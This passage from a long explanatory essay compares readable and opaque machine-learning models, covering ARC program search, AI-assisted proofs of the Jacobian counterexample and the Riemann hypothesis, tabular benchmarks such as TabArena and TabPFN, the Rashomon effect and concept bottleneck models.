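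Suppose in the first pair, a blue square moves from the top left of a 3 × 3 grid to the top right. "Reflect the grid left to right" fits this, and so does "move the square to the right-hand edge". If the square starts in the middle column, the first program leaves it there and the second moves it. A second pair with the square in the middle column could therefore rule out one of the programs, because a system can run both on every pair and discard the one that fails. A network that predicts the output grid directly provides no rule to check in this way.

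Two cheap systems illustrate the two approaches. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for programs that describe the grids compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, at $0.000035 per puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network to predict grids directly. It solved 44% of the puzzles in the first version but 7% in the second. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

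Newer systems have far exceeded these scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the contest results of December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The contest scores only the answer grids, so these figures don't show whether writing programs works better than predicting grids.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's mechanism as a program. The system tests the program against everything that has happened so far, revises it when a prediction fails, and plans moves by running it. A score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than a person playing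 for the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method and 13.33% without it. The researchers gave the model a second attempt at games it did poorly on and kept the better score, but that is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

Models soon improved without this method. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on non-public games in the standard set-up. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led that set-up with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there, and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. An explicit program of the game may therefore no longer be necessary for a high score, but it still lets a person find and correct the line that caused a bad move.

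### Discovery and justification

The language models in AlphaEvolve and in Zeng and colleagues' system are black boxes, but that does not necessarily make their results suspect. Philosophers have long distinguished between finding a hypothesis and justifying it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it fitted the experimental evidence, regardless of how he had found it.

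FunSearch's cap set is an even clearer case, because a computer can check it regardless of how it was found. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer only has to go through the set's 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. Faithfulness isn't a problem either, since a formula, like a rule list, is itself the model.

When a formula is learned from data, however, the search does affect the justification. If a wrong formula has a one in 10,000 chance of fitting the data closely, a program that tries a million wrong formulas will find about 100 that fit. Someone who doesn't know how many formulas the program tried cannot tell how impressive the selected formula's fit is. A language model's training data may also have included the test data. Testing a formula on observations made after the search avoids both problems. The discovery of Neptune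 provided such a test for Titius's formula.

### Proofs that are certain but not yet understood

Mathematics is the best field for testing whether a checked result is enough, because a proof can settle a question. In 2026, AI systems produced two very different examples.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, points close to one another always go to different places. The conjecture was that the map can then be reversed everywhere by another polynomial map. On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map turns x, y and z into:

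- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse this one. For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the three formulas give:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

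*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a computer check dated the same day.

A student can follow this arithmetic without learning why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that the map looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms, but all of them cancel, even though each of the three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients.

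Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways. This is why the map sends three different points to the same place (the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2)). A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to the linear part, and nearby points remain separate. The last step is to find a three-dimensional slice of this larger problem that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies this by calculation in his post on What's new, but says that a fully satisfactory geometric reason is still missing. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another approach, explaining which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

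The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far longer, at 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. Community members confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that the proof depends only on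 Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

No human has read the entire AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Like the 3,085 intensive-care rules, it is too large for anyone to follow as a whole. It came without an explanatory paper, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

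On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. They posted a second edition, meant to be readable, of about 300,000 lines. It is about four times as long as the compact one, so counting symbols, as symbolic regression does, can be a poor measure of how easy something is to understand. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. For now, readers have to rely on the Lean code for those proofs.

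In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had already described this situation in September, after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without grasping some of its main ideas. They conclude that a certified answer is not yet a real solution if people cannot understand the proof.

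Whether a Lean proof is enough depends on what people need it for. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough to remove the "if" from the many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". But someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know which ideas make it work. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as they get credit for proving open problems.

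## Comparing accuracy on tabular data

In 2001 Breiman illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity with school grades. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In his tests, the difference in accuracy depended heavily on the task. In recognising letters of the alphabet from measurements of their shapes, a single tree got 12.4% wrong and a forest 3.4%. In predicting diabetes, the tree got 25.3% wrong and the forest 24.2%. Both readable and opaque models have improved a great deal since then, so researchers have had to compare them again.

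### How to make the comparison fair

A comparison can favour one method by accident, especially when it appears in a paper that introduces that method. Five precautions help:

1. Split the data in a way that matches how people will use the model, and use the same splits for every method. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts who have the same records of transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a random split is right. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions, so all the training data must be older than the test data. Similarly, a company that wants to sell a readmission model to new hospitals should never put patients from the same hospital in both the training and the test data.

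2. Give every method the same tuning budget, and tune it only on training data. Suppose someone tries 200 equally good settings of a model, and each test score is off by about 0.01 AUC at random. If these errors are independent, the best of the 200 will look about 0.027 better than it is. Nested cross-validation prevents this. It splits each training set again, chooses the settings on these inner splits, and uses the outer test set only for the final score.

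3. Repeat everything with different random splits. This matters most for small datasets, where a few unusual cases can decide which method wins.

4. Report how large the differences are as well as who won. A method could win on every dataset by 0.001 AUC, which hardly anyone would notice in use.

5. Test the finished models on data that differ from the training data, without tuning them again.

### TabArena in 2025

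*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful large comparison that includes a readable model, and it takes the first four precautions. It kept only 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, dropping duplicates, artificial data, images converted to tables, and tasks for which a random split would be wrong. Each remaining dataset has between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The study tested 16 kinds of model, most with default settings and 200 random alternatives, and repeated the outer cross-validation up to ten times. In all, it trained about 25 million models.

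They compared the models by Elo rating, a system from chess. Each dataset counts as a series of matches in which the model with the lower error wins. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Elo with default settings | Elo after tuning and combining | Error reduction still possible |
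|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

(LightGBM adds up many trees, each of which corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left. Like a random forest, it is opaque because there are so many trees.)

After tuning, the EBM was 277 points behind the best network, so the network should beat it about 83% of the time. LightGBM should beat the EBM about 80% of the time, and the EBM should beat linear or logistic regression about 90% of the time.

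Elo ignores the size of each win, so Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best model's error was than each model's error on the same dataset. The last column of the table shows the averages. For the EBM, the best model's error was 14.4% lower on average. For yes-or-no outcomes, they defined error as 1 minus the AUC. If the EBM scored 0.80 on a dataset with this average gap, its error would be 0.20, the best model's error would be 0.171, and the best AUC would be about 0.83. A network with the average gap for RealMLP would score about 0.82. Hospitals would differ on whether to give up two or three hundredths of AUC for a model that doctors can read.

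With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM had almost the same rating. Tuning put LightGBM 214 points ahead, and combining several tuned versions increased the lead to 240. The EBM also had a fair chance to benefit from tuning, since its developers supplied the range of settings to try. A few of its training runs exceeded the one-hour limit, which helped it slightly.

The EBM in the table may no longer be readable, because it combines several models. Even the default version consists of eight EBMs, each trained without a different eighth of the training data, and the final version also combines several settings. For the 13 datasets with a numerical outcome, the combined model is still readable, because the average of several sums of curves is itself a sum of curves. A user could average the eight age curves and plot the result.

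For the 38 classification datasets, it depends on what the program averages. Averaging the log-odds gives another additive model, but averaging the probabilities does not. Suppose one EBM has learned log-odds of 4 × A and another 4 × B, where A and B are yes-or-no columns. Their average probabilities are:

- neither A nor B: 50%, or log-odds of 0
- only A, or only B: 74%, or log-odds of 1.05
- both: 98%, or log-odds of 4

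In an additive model, A and B together would give 2.1. Here A adds 1.05 without B and 2.95 with it, so no single curve for A describes its effect. Real EBMs trained on mostly the same rows will disagree much less, and the discrepancy should be small. Still, a hospital that needs one readable model should average the curves and test the result, because the rating applies to the combination. It should also count the pairs of columns, since merging members that use different pairs produces a model with more surfaces to read.

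TabArena included no rule lists, sparse trees or scoring systems, so its results show roughly how much accuracy a user loses with an EBM, but not how much they would lose with a list of eight rules.

### Pretrained networks take the lead

In 2025 the networks at the top of the full table learned each dataset from scratch. By mid-2026 pretrained networks had overtaken them. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, a company that develops such models, describes one of them. TabPFN-3 is trained only on artificial tables. A program creates a network of causes and effects, generates a table from it and hides some of the outcomes, and TabPFN-3 learns to predict them from the rest of the table. After training on a very large number of these tables, it can use a real table, such as one of past patients and their outcomes, to predict the outcomes of new patients without changing its weights.

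The classification version has 53 million parameters. In its last step, it averages the past patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients it treats as similar to the new one. A doctor could therefore find out which past patients counted most, but not why the network treated them as similar.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the official TabArena leaderboard as it stood on June 10, 2026. TabPFN-3 was the best single model, scoring 1,673 points without tuning. RealMLP had 1,513, LightGBM 1,433, the EBM 1,272 and linear models 962. The EBM was now 401 points behind TabPFN-3, which implies that it would lose to that model about 91% of the time.

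In the same figures, the gap between LightGBM and the EBM shrank from 240 Elo points to 161. This may not mean that the EBM is catching up, because a model's Elo rating depends on which other models it is compared with. LightGBM could lose points because strong new competitors beat it more often. Error is a better guide to what changed. In 2025 the lowest error on a dataset was on average 8.3% below LightGBM's. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from September, it was 16.4% below. If LightGBM and the EBM have not changed, the gap between the EBM's error and the lowest error has grown from 14.4% to roughly 22%.

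A version called TabPFN-3.5-Thinking led all five of TabArena's rankings in that report, including the separate ones for small and medium datasets. Competition among pretrained networks is now intense. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) describes a network that scored 1,676 at the end of October, 50 points above TabPFN-3 but only 11th among 99 entries. The researchers started from an existing network and got much of their improvement in predicting numbers by improving the artificial training tables.

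Some of TabArena's creators also work on TabPFN, but they publish their code, scores and predictions, so others can check the ranking. A more serious limitation is that TabArena uses only random splits. For example, Wang and Rudin's patients all came from one hospital, and a good score on a random sample of them would not show how a model performs at other hospitals.

*Beyond IID* tested this kind of problem on 142 datasets, with up to a million training rows. Some datasets were split randomly, some were split by time so that models trained on earlier cases and were tested on later ones, and some were split so that the test data came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. The three pretrained networks in the study did best on small datasets and random splits, and stayed competitive on later cases when there were at most 100,000 training rows. On new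 groups and very large datasets, they did worse than boosted trees and networks trained from scratch.

Newer pretrained networks have done better. Cheng and colleagues found several of them, including TabPFN-3.5, at the top on the 44 datasets in this collection with numerical outcomes, though that ranking combines random splits with harder ones. The only readable model in *Beyond IID* was linear or logistic regression, so these results don't show whether an EBM or a rule list would lose less accuracy than a pretrained network in a new hospital.

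### Comparisons in which the gap is small

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) found a much smaller loss of accuracy from making models readable. The study used nested cross-validation on 24 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and counted the parts a reader would have to inspect in each finished model. XGBoost is another program for boosted trees, and IAIML-R is Krishnamoorthy's own method, which adds up weighted patterns of one or two conditions.

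| Model | Mean AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and linear terms |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 patterns and columns |

The EBM's error was only about 1.5% higher than LightGBM's. RuleFit's was 10% higher, but it had far fewer parts. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that these counts need to be compared with care. Each cell in the EBM is one step of a curve or one square of a surface, and a reader can take in a whole curve at a glance, which isn't possible with leaves spread over hundreds of trees. RuleFit's rules typically have three or four conditions each, so they take longer to read than Krishnamoorthy's patterns.

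Several differences could explain why the EBM came so much closer to LightGBM here than in TabArena. Elo accounts for part of the gap in TabArena because it turns a small but consistent disadvantage into a large one, but the EBM was still about 7% worse than LightGBM when measured by error. TabArena also averaged many versions of each model, which helped LightGBM more than the EBM, and its datasets include numerical outcomes and outcomes with more than two classes. Krishnamoorthy's comparison shows that an EBM can match individually tuned boosted trees on ordinary yes-or-no problems. However, boosted trees were no longer the strongest opaque models when he published it, and he tested neither RealMLP nor any pretrained network.

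Accuracy on his 16 artificial datasets depended heavily on which kind of readable model was used. In one dataset, two pairs of columns among 100 determine the outcome, and neither column of a pair is informative alone, which is the situation in which greedy trees fail. IAIML-A, a variant of his method that searches for such pairs and combines their values by simple arithmetic, reached an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.956 for the EBM and 0.870 for LightGBM. In another dataset, the outcome depends on the remainder after a division, which that arithmetic cannot express. IAIML-A scored 0.710, while IAIML-R, which uses ranges of values instead, scored 0.997. When the outcome depended on three columns at a time, all the models, readable or not, did little better than guessing.

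A larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets but included no opaque model. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, the methods ranked clearly. EBMs and symbolic regression were at the top, with no significant difference between them, and single decision trees and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage, but most of the other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how well a straight line fits it. This worked for numerical outcomes but mostly failed for yes-or-no ones, so anyone with a yes-or-no problem has to try several readable models.

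The study also compared GOSDT's optimal trees with greedy ones. The optimal trees were much smaller, but they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to train. This seems to conflict with van der Linden and colleagues, who found optimal trees more accurate at a given depth. The scoring may explain the difference. Billa and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags. GOSDT instead minimises the number of errors, which it can do by ignoring a rare outcome, and its results were sensitive to how rare the outcome was. A user who cares about rare cases should check that the program optimises for them before running a slow exact search.

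Billa and colleagues also took the fifth precaution. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases between training and test data by up to a factor of two. For numerical outcomes, they withheld a quarter of the range, which would mean, for instance, training on cheaper houses and testing on the most expensive ones. In these numerical tests, the EBM and symbolic regression stayed near the top of the ranking and regularised linear models held up relatively well, but decision trees and regression with polynomial terms fell. A tree cannot predict a price higher than any in its training data, because each leaf gives an average of its training cases, whereas a line or a formula continues beyond the data.

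Earlier work also found that additive models perform well. Billa and colleagues describe a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though it concentrated on models that add up curves. Single decision trees, however, fell far behind on some datasets in the tests published with XNNTab, a neural network designed to have readable features. On the same table, EBMs can therefore be nearly as accurate as opaque models while short trees are less accurate.

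### Why noise might favour simple models

Breiman noticed that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five columns out of 30 for a regression, and several of the resulting models are often within 1% of the best. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin uses this effect to explain why simple models so often do well on tables. She argues that noise enlarges the Rashomon set (the models whose error is within a small margin of the best), and that a large set is likely to contain a simple model.

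The effect of noise is easiest to see when it flips yes-or-no outcomes at random. If a share q of the outcomes flip, a model's expected error becomes

q + (1 − 2q) × original error

Suppose a complex model gets 2% of cases wrong without noise and a simple one gets 8% wrong. If 30% of the outcomes flip, their errors rise to 30.8% and 33.2%. The difference shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2.4. With a margin of 3 points, the noise brings the simple model into the Rashomon set.

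Noise also makes complex models overfit more. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Rudin co-wrote, describes how this affects the choice of model. The person building the model sees the overfitting through cross-validation and chooses a simpler class of models, in which good models usually make up a larger share of the class.

To get from a large Rashomon set to a simple model, one more step is necessary. Suppose the good models make up a share r of all the models in a complex class, and the class contains k simple models scattered through it at random. The chance that at least one of them is good is

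1 − (1 − r)^k

If one model in 1,000 is good and the 5,000 simple models are a random sample of all models, the chance that at least one simple model is good is 99.3%. If only one in a million is good, the chance is 0.5%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved results of this kind in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They also proved that if every complex model has a simple one close to it, and the Rashomon set (the set of good models) contains a whole neighbourhood of some good model, then the set must contain a simple model.

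The argument depends on some conditions:

- The simple models have to be spread through the larger class, or close to its good members. Suppose the outcome depends on a combination of six columns, and every simple model is no better than a coin toss. With 30% of outcomes flipped, the right complex model has an error of 30% and the simple ones still have 50%. Noise has shrunk the gap from 50 points to 20, but that is nowhere near enough.

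- The user has to be willing to accept the margin. A larger margin always gives a larger set, so saying that a set is large means little unless the margin comes with it.

- The noise has to be in the world and not just in the records. If chance events really do send patients back to hospital, then the 2.4 points in the example are the true cost of the simple model, or 24 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. If clerks entered 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the simple model still makes 60 more mistakes per 1,000, and the faulty records hide most of them.

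- Someone has to find the simple model. The argument shows that one probably exists, and programs such as GOSDT are useful because a greedy search can miss it.

This explains the pattern in Breiman's results. A person can identify a clear letter with near certainty, so almost all of a model's errors on letters are avoidable, and a forest could avoid many that a tree made. Rudin calls such problems deterministic. Whether someone develops diabetes depends on many factors that are not in the table, so most of both models' errors were unavoidable.

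### The recidivism comparison

A well-known example of a noisy problem is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula that can draw on more than 100 items of information. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrests of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time on these data, and logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions about 67%. The short rule list that CORELS found for the same county was about as accurate as COMPAS.

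COMPAS is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is an opaque model or a fairly simple formula. This result is therefore weak evidence that readable models can beat black boxes, although people have often cited it that way. Dressel and Farid's test of a support vector machine is more relevant, because that model is opaque and can draw curved boundaries between the classes. It did no better than their two-column formula. The data have remained difficult, and Krishnamoorthy lists them among the real datasets on which AUCs stayed below 0.80. However, the support vector machine comparison predates pretrained tabular networks, so it cannot show that a network from 2026 would do no better.

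### Testing the claim against the 2026 results

Rudin claims that a good simple model usually exists, and also that complex neural networks cannot help on noisy problems. TabArena allows a rough test of the second claim, because about half of its 51 datasets concern noisy outcomes, such as whether a customer will leave, a borrower will default or a diabetic patient will return to hospital. If pretrained networks were no better than EBMs on this half and beat them every time on the other half, they would win about 75% of all comparisons, which is an Elo gap of about 190 points. The gap between TabPFN-3 and the EBM in June 2026 was 401 points. It is 298 even if we take the bottom of TabPFN-3's 95% confidence interval and the top of the EBM's.

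The test is rough because Elo ratings reflect matches against the whole field, not just those between these two models. Still, the gap would be hard to explain unless pretrained networks also beat EBMs on many of the noisy datasets, so the claim that networks cannot help when outcomes are noisy is probably wrong. The results are compatible with networks helping only a little on such data, because Elo does not measure how large the wins were. Billa and colleagues come closest to separating datasets by noise. They measured how badly each case's nearest neighbour predicts its outcome, and found that nearly all the readable models performed worse, to a similar degree, when this error was high. But the error also rises when the true pattern is complicated, and the study included no conventional opaque networks for comparison.

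Pretraining also weakens one step of Rudin's argument. Noise makes complex models worse because they have to learn millions of weights from one noisy table and end up fitting the noise. TabPFN-3 learns its weights beforehand from artificial tables and does not adjust them to the hospital's data. This pretraining works somewhat like background knowledge, since it makes some patterns more plausible than others before the network processes any patient data. A large network can therefore have millions of weights without overfitting in the way the argument assumes. Rudin's point that noise shrinks the differences between models still holds, because no model can predict random variation.

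A hospital can compare an EBM and TabPFN-3 on its own records by training both on earlier patients and testing them on later ones. The test would show how many more readmissions TabPFN-3 catches than the EBM at the same rate of false alarms. With default settings, each model trains in about five seconds per 1,000 rows on suitable hardware, and Prior Labs' licence allows internal evaluation.

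## Comparing accuracy on images and language

Every table in TabArena came with columns that people had already chosen and named, but photographs and doctors' notes don't. A computer stores a photograph as the brightness of each pixel and a note as a string of characters, so something has to turn those pixels or characters into meaningful features before a rule can use them.

### Why rules over raw pixels fail

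In a hospital table, the "age" column means the same thing in every row, but the pixel in row 100, column 100 may show a beak in one photograph and a leaf in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel but not what the picture shows.

Suppose a rule learner has to detect a dark cross, three pixels high and three wide, anywhere in an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each condition in its rules has to test a particular pixel, so the learner needs a separate rule for each of the cross's 222 × 222 = 49,284 possible positions. These rules would still miss a cross that was slightly larger or tilted.

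*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information. Images and text do lose information when their pixels or words are swapped, because much of their meaning is in the arrangement. A decision tree that tests one input at a time makes poor use of that arrangement.

A single letter, like a single pixel, means little by itself. Rules about whole words work better, but a rule that flags any discharge note containing "falls" would flag both "several falls this year" and "no falls this year".

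### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Until 2012, most vision researchers designed features by hand. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe the network that changed those researchers' minds. It had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Entries in the 2012 ImageNet contest could name five categories for each photograph, and an answer was wrong if none of the five was correct. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on extra photographs, but a single network without the extra data had an error rate of about 18%.

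The network avoids the problem of the 49,284 rules by using the same weights everywhere in the image. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights (11 × 11 pixels × 3 colours). The network slides each filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so one filter can detect an edge anywhere, much as one rule with variables covers every pair of hospital wards. Through training, the filters came to detect patches of colour and edges at various angles.

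Later layers combine these signals, and the last layer before the answer represents the photograph as 4,096 numbers. Two photographs of elephants in different poses get similar numbers, although their pixels are very different. A person can understand many of the first filters by looking at them, but not the 4,096 numbers.

The runner-up was hardly readable either, because it averaged several classifiers that used long lists of image statistics. The contest therefore showed that learned features beat hand-designed ones, but not how much accuracy a readable model would lose. Within a year or two most of the field had switched to deep networks, which learn their own features, and by 2015 the error had fallen by another factor of three. Since then, people who want an explainable vision system have mostly tried to keep part of it readable while a network learns the features.

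### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores the image for each of several named concepts, such as "bone spur", and a simpler model computes the answer from those scores alone. A hospital could use the same design for text. A network would fill in columns such as "missed appointments" from the doctor's notes, and the readmission list would use those columns to predict readmission.

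Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had also graded. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent: both parts learn from people's concept labels.
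- Sequential: the network learns the concepts first, and the second part then learns from the network's scores.
- Joint: both parts learn together, and the program minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and in the final answer.

| Model | Birds misidentified | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
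| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Unrestricted network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Unrestricted network that also learned the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The network in the last row is the fairest comparison, because it had the same extra labels as the bottlenecks but did not have to base its answer on them. The best bottleneck was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than that network on birds and no less accurate on knees. The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well, since radiologists use those concepts to assign the grade.

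The second part also varies in how readable it is. For birds, it is a weighted sum of the 112 attributes for each species, which makes 22,400 weights in all but only 112 for any one species. For knees, it is another small neural network, though it has only ten inputs.

A bottleneck also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the unrestricted network.

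### What the concept scores contain

The main objection to concept bottlenecks, and to hybrids in which a network supplies the symbols for logical rules, is that the explanation covers only the steps after the network. A reader can see that a high score for "bone spur" led to a grade of severe arthritis, but not why the network identified a particular shadow as a bone spur, which was the difficult step.

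Defenders can reply that the radiologist does not need to know how the network found the spur, because she can look at the X-ray herself. This is a good reply if the score depends on the spur, but if it depends on something else, she may agree with the score and still be wrong about why the model gave it.

Researchers call it leakage when a score carries information that its name does not suggest. Suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.90 for every crow and 0.95 for every raven. A reader would conclude that both birds have black wings, but the second part of the model could use the difference in scores to tell them apart.

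In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found that the concepts may make no difference in many recent bottlenecks. These models compute each concept score as a weighted sum of image features, and the answer as a weighted sum of the scores. Together, the two steps amount to a single weighted sum of the features. For example, if the features are a and b and the concept scores are a + b and a − b, then half the sum of the scores is a, regardless of what the concepts are called. On a task with 100 categories of photograph, such models scored above 85% when the concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs", and also when they were terms from Roman law.

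Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained ordinary classifiers on the attributes that people had recorded for each bird photograph, without the photograph itself. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas widely used bottleneck models identify more than 70%. A bottleneck model that relied only on the named attributes could still exceed 37.5%, because only one person labelled each photograph and a network can detect gradations that yes-or-no labels leave out. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the bottleneck models use much more than those attributes.

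Part of the problem is that Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all photographs of a species the same 112 labels, even if a branch hides the bird's legs in some of them. These shared labels differ from what people recorded for the individual photographs about 18% of the time. Bottlenecks still predict the shared labels correctly about 95% of the time, which they could hardly do by relying only on what is visible. A model can get every label right by recognising the species first and then inferring its attributes, which is the reverse of the reasoning that a bottleneck is supposed to show.

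Saralajew and colleagues also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such as the wing, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. The prediction often depended on that part of the image more than the score shown to the reader indicated.

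### Attempts at repair

Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step before the concept scores so that the two weighted sums no longer collapse into one. With random strings as concepts, accuracy then fell by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would get 1% on this task, so even the meaningless scores contain a lot of information about the image.

With relevant concepts, the repaired model scored 82.3%. Training it to imitate an unrestricted classifier that used the same image features raised this to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the classifier itself. On Places365, a harder scene-recognition task, the figures were 35.4% and 47.3%. With a stronger image network, the gap on the 100 categories shrank to about half a point (96.1% against 96.6%). Tapli and colleagues caution that these models still need checking for leakage, so the similar scores may come partly from information outside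 the named concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues tried computing each concept score from one small patch of the photograph at a time. They then measured how many birds a simple classifier could identify from the scores alone:

| Area behind each score | Concepts correct | Birds identified |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
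| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

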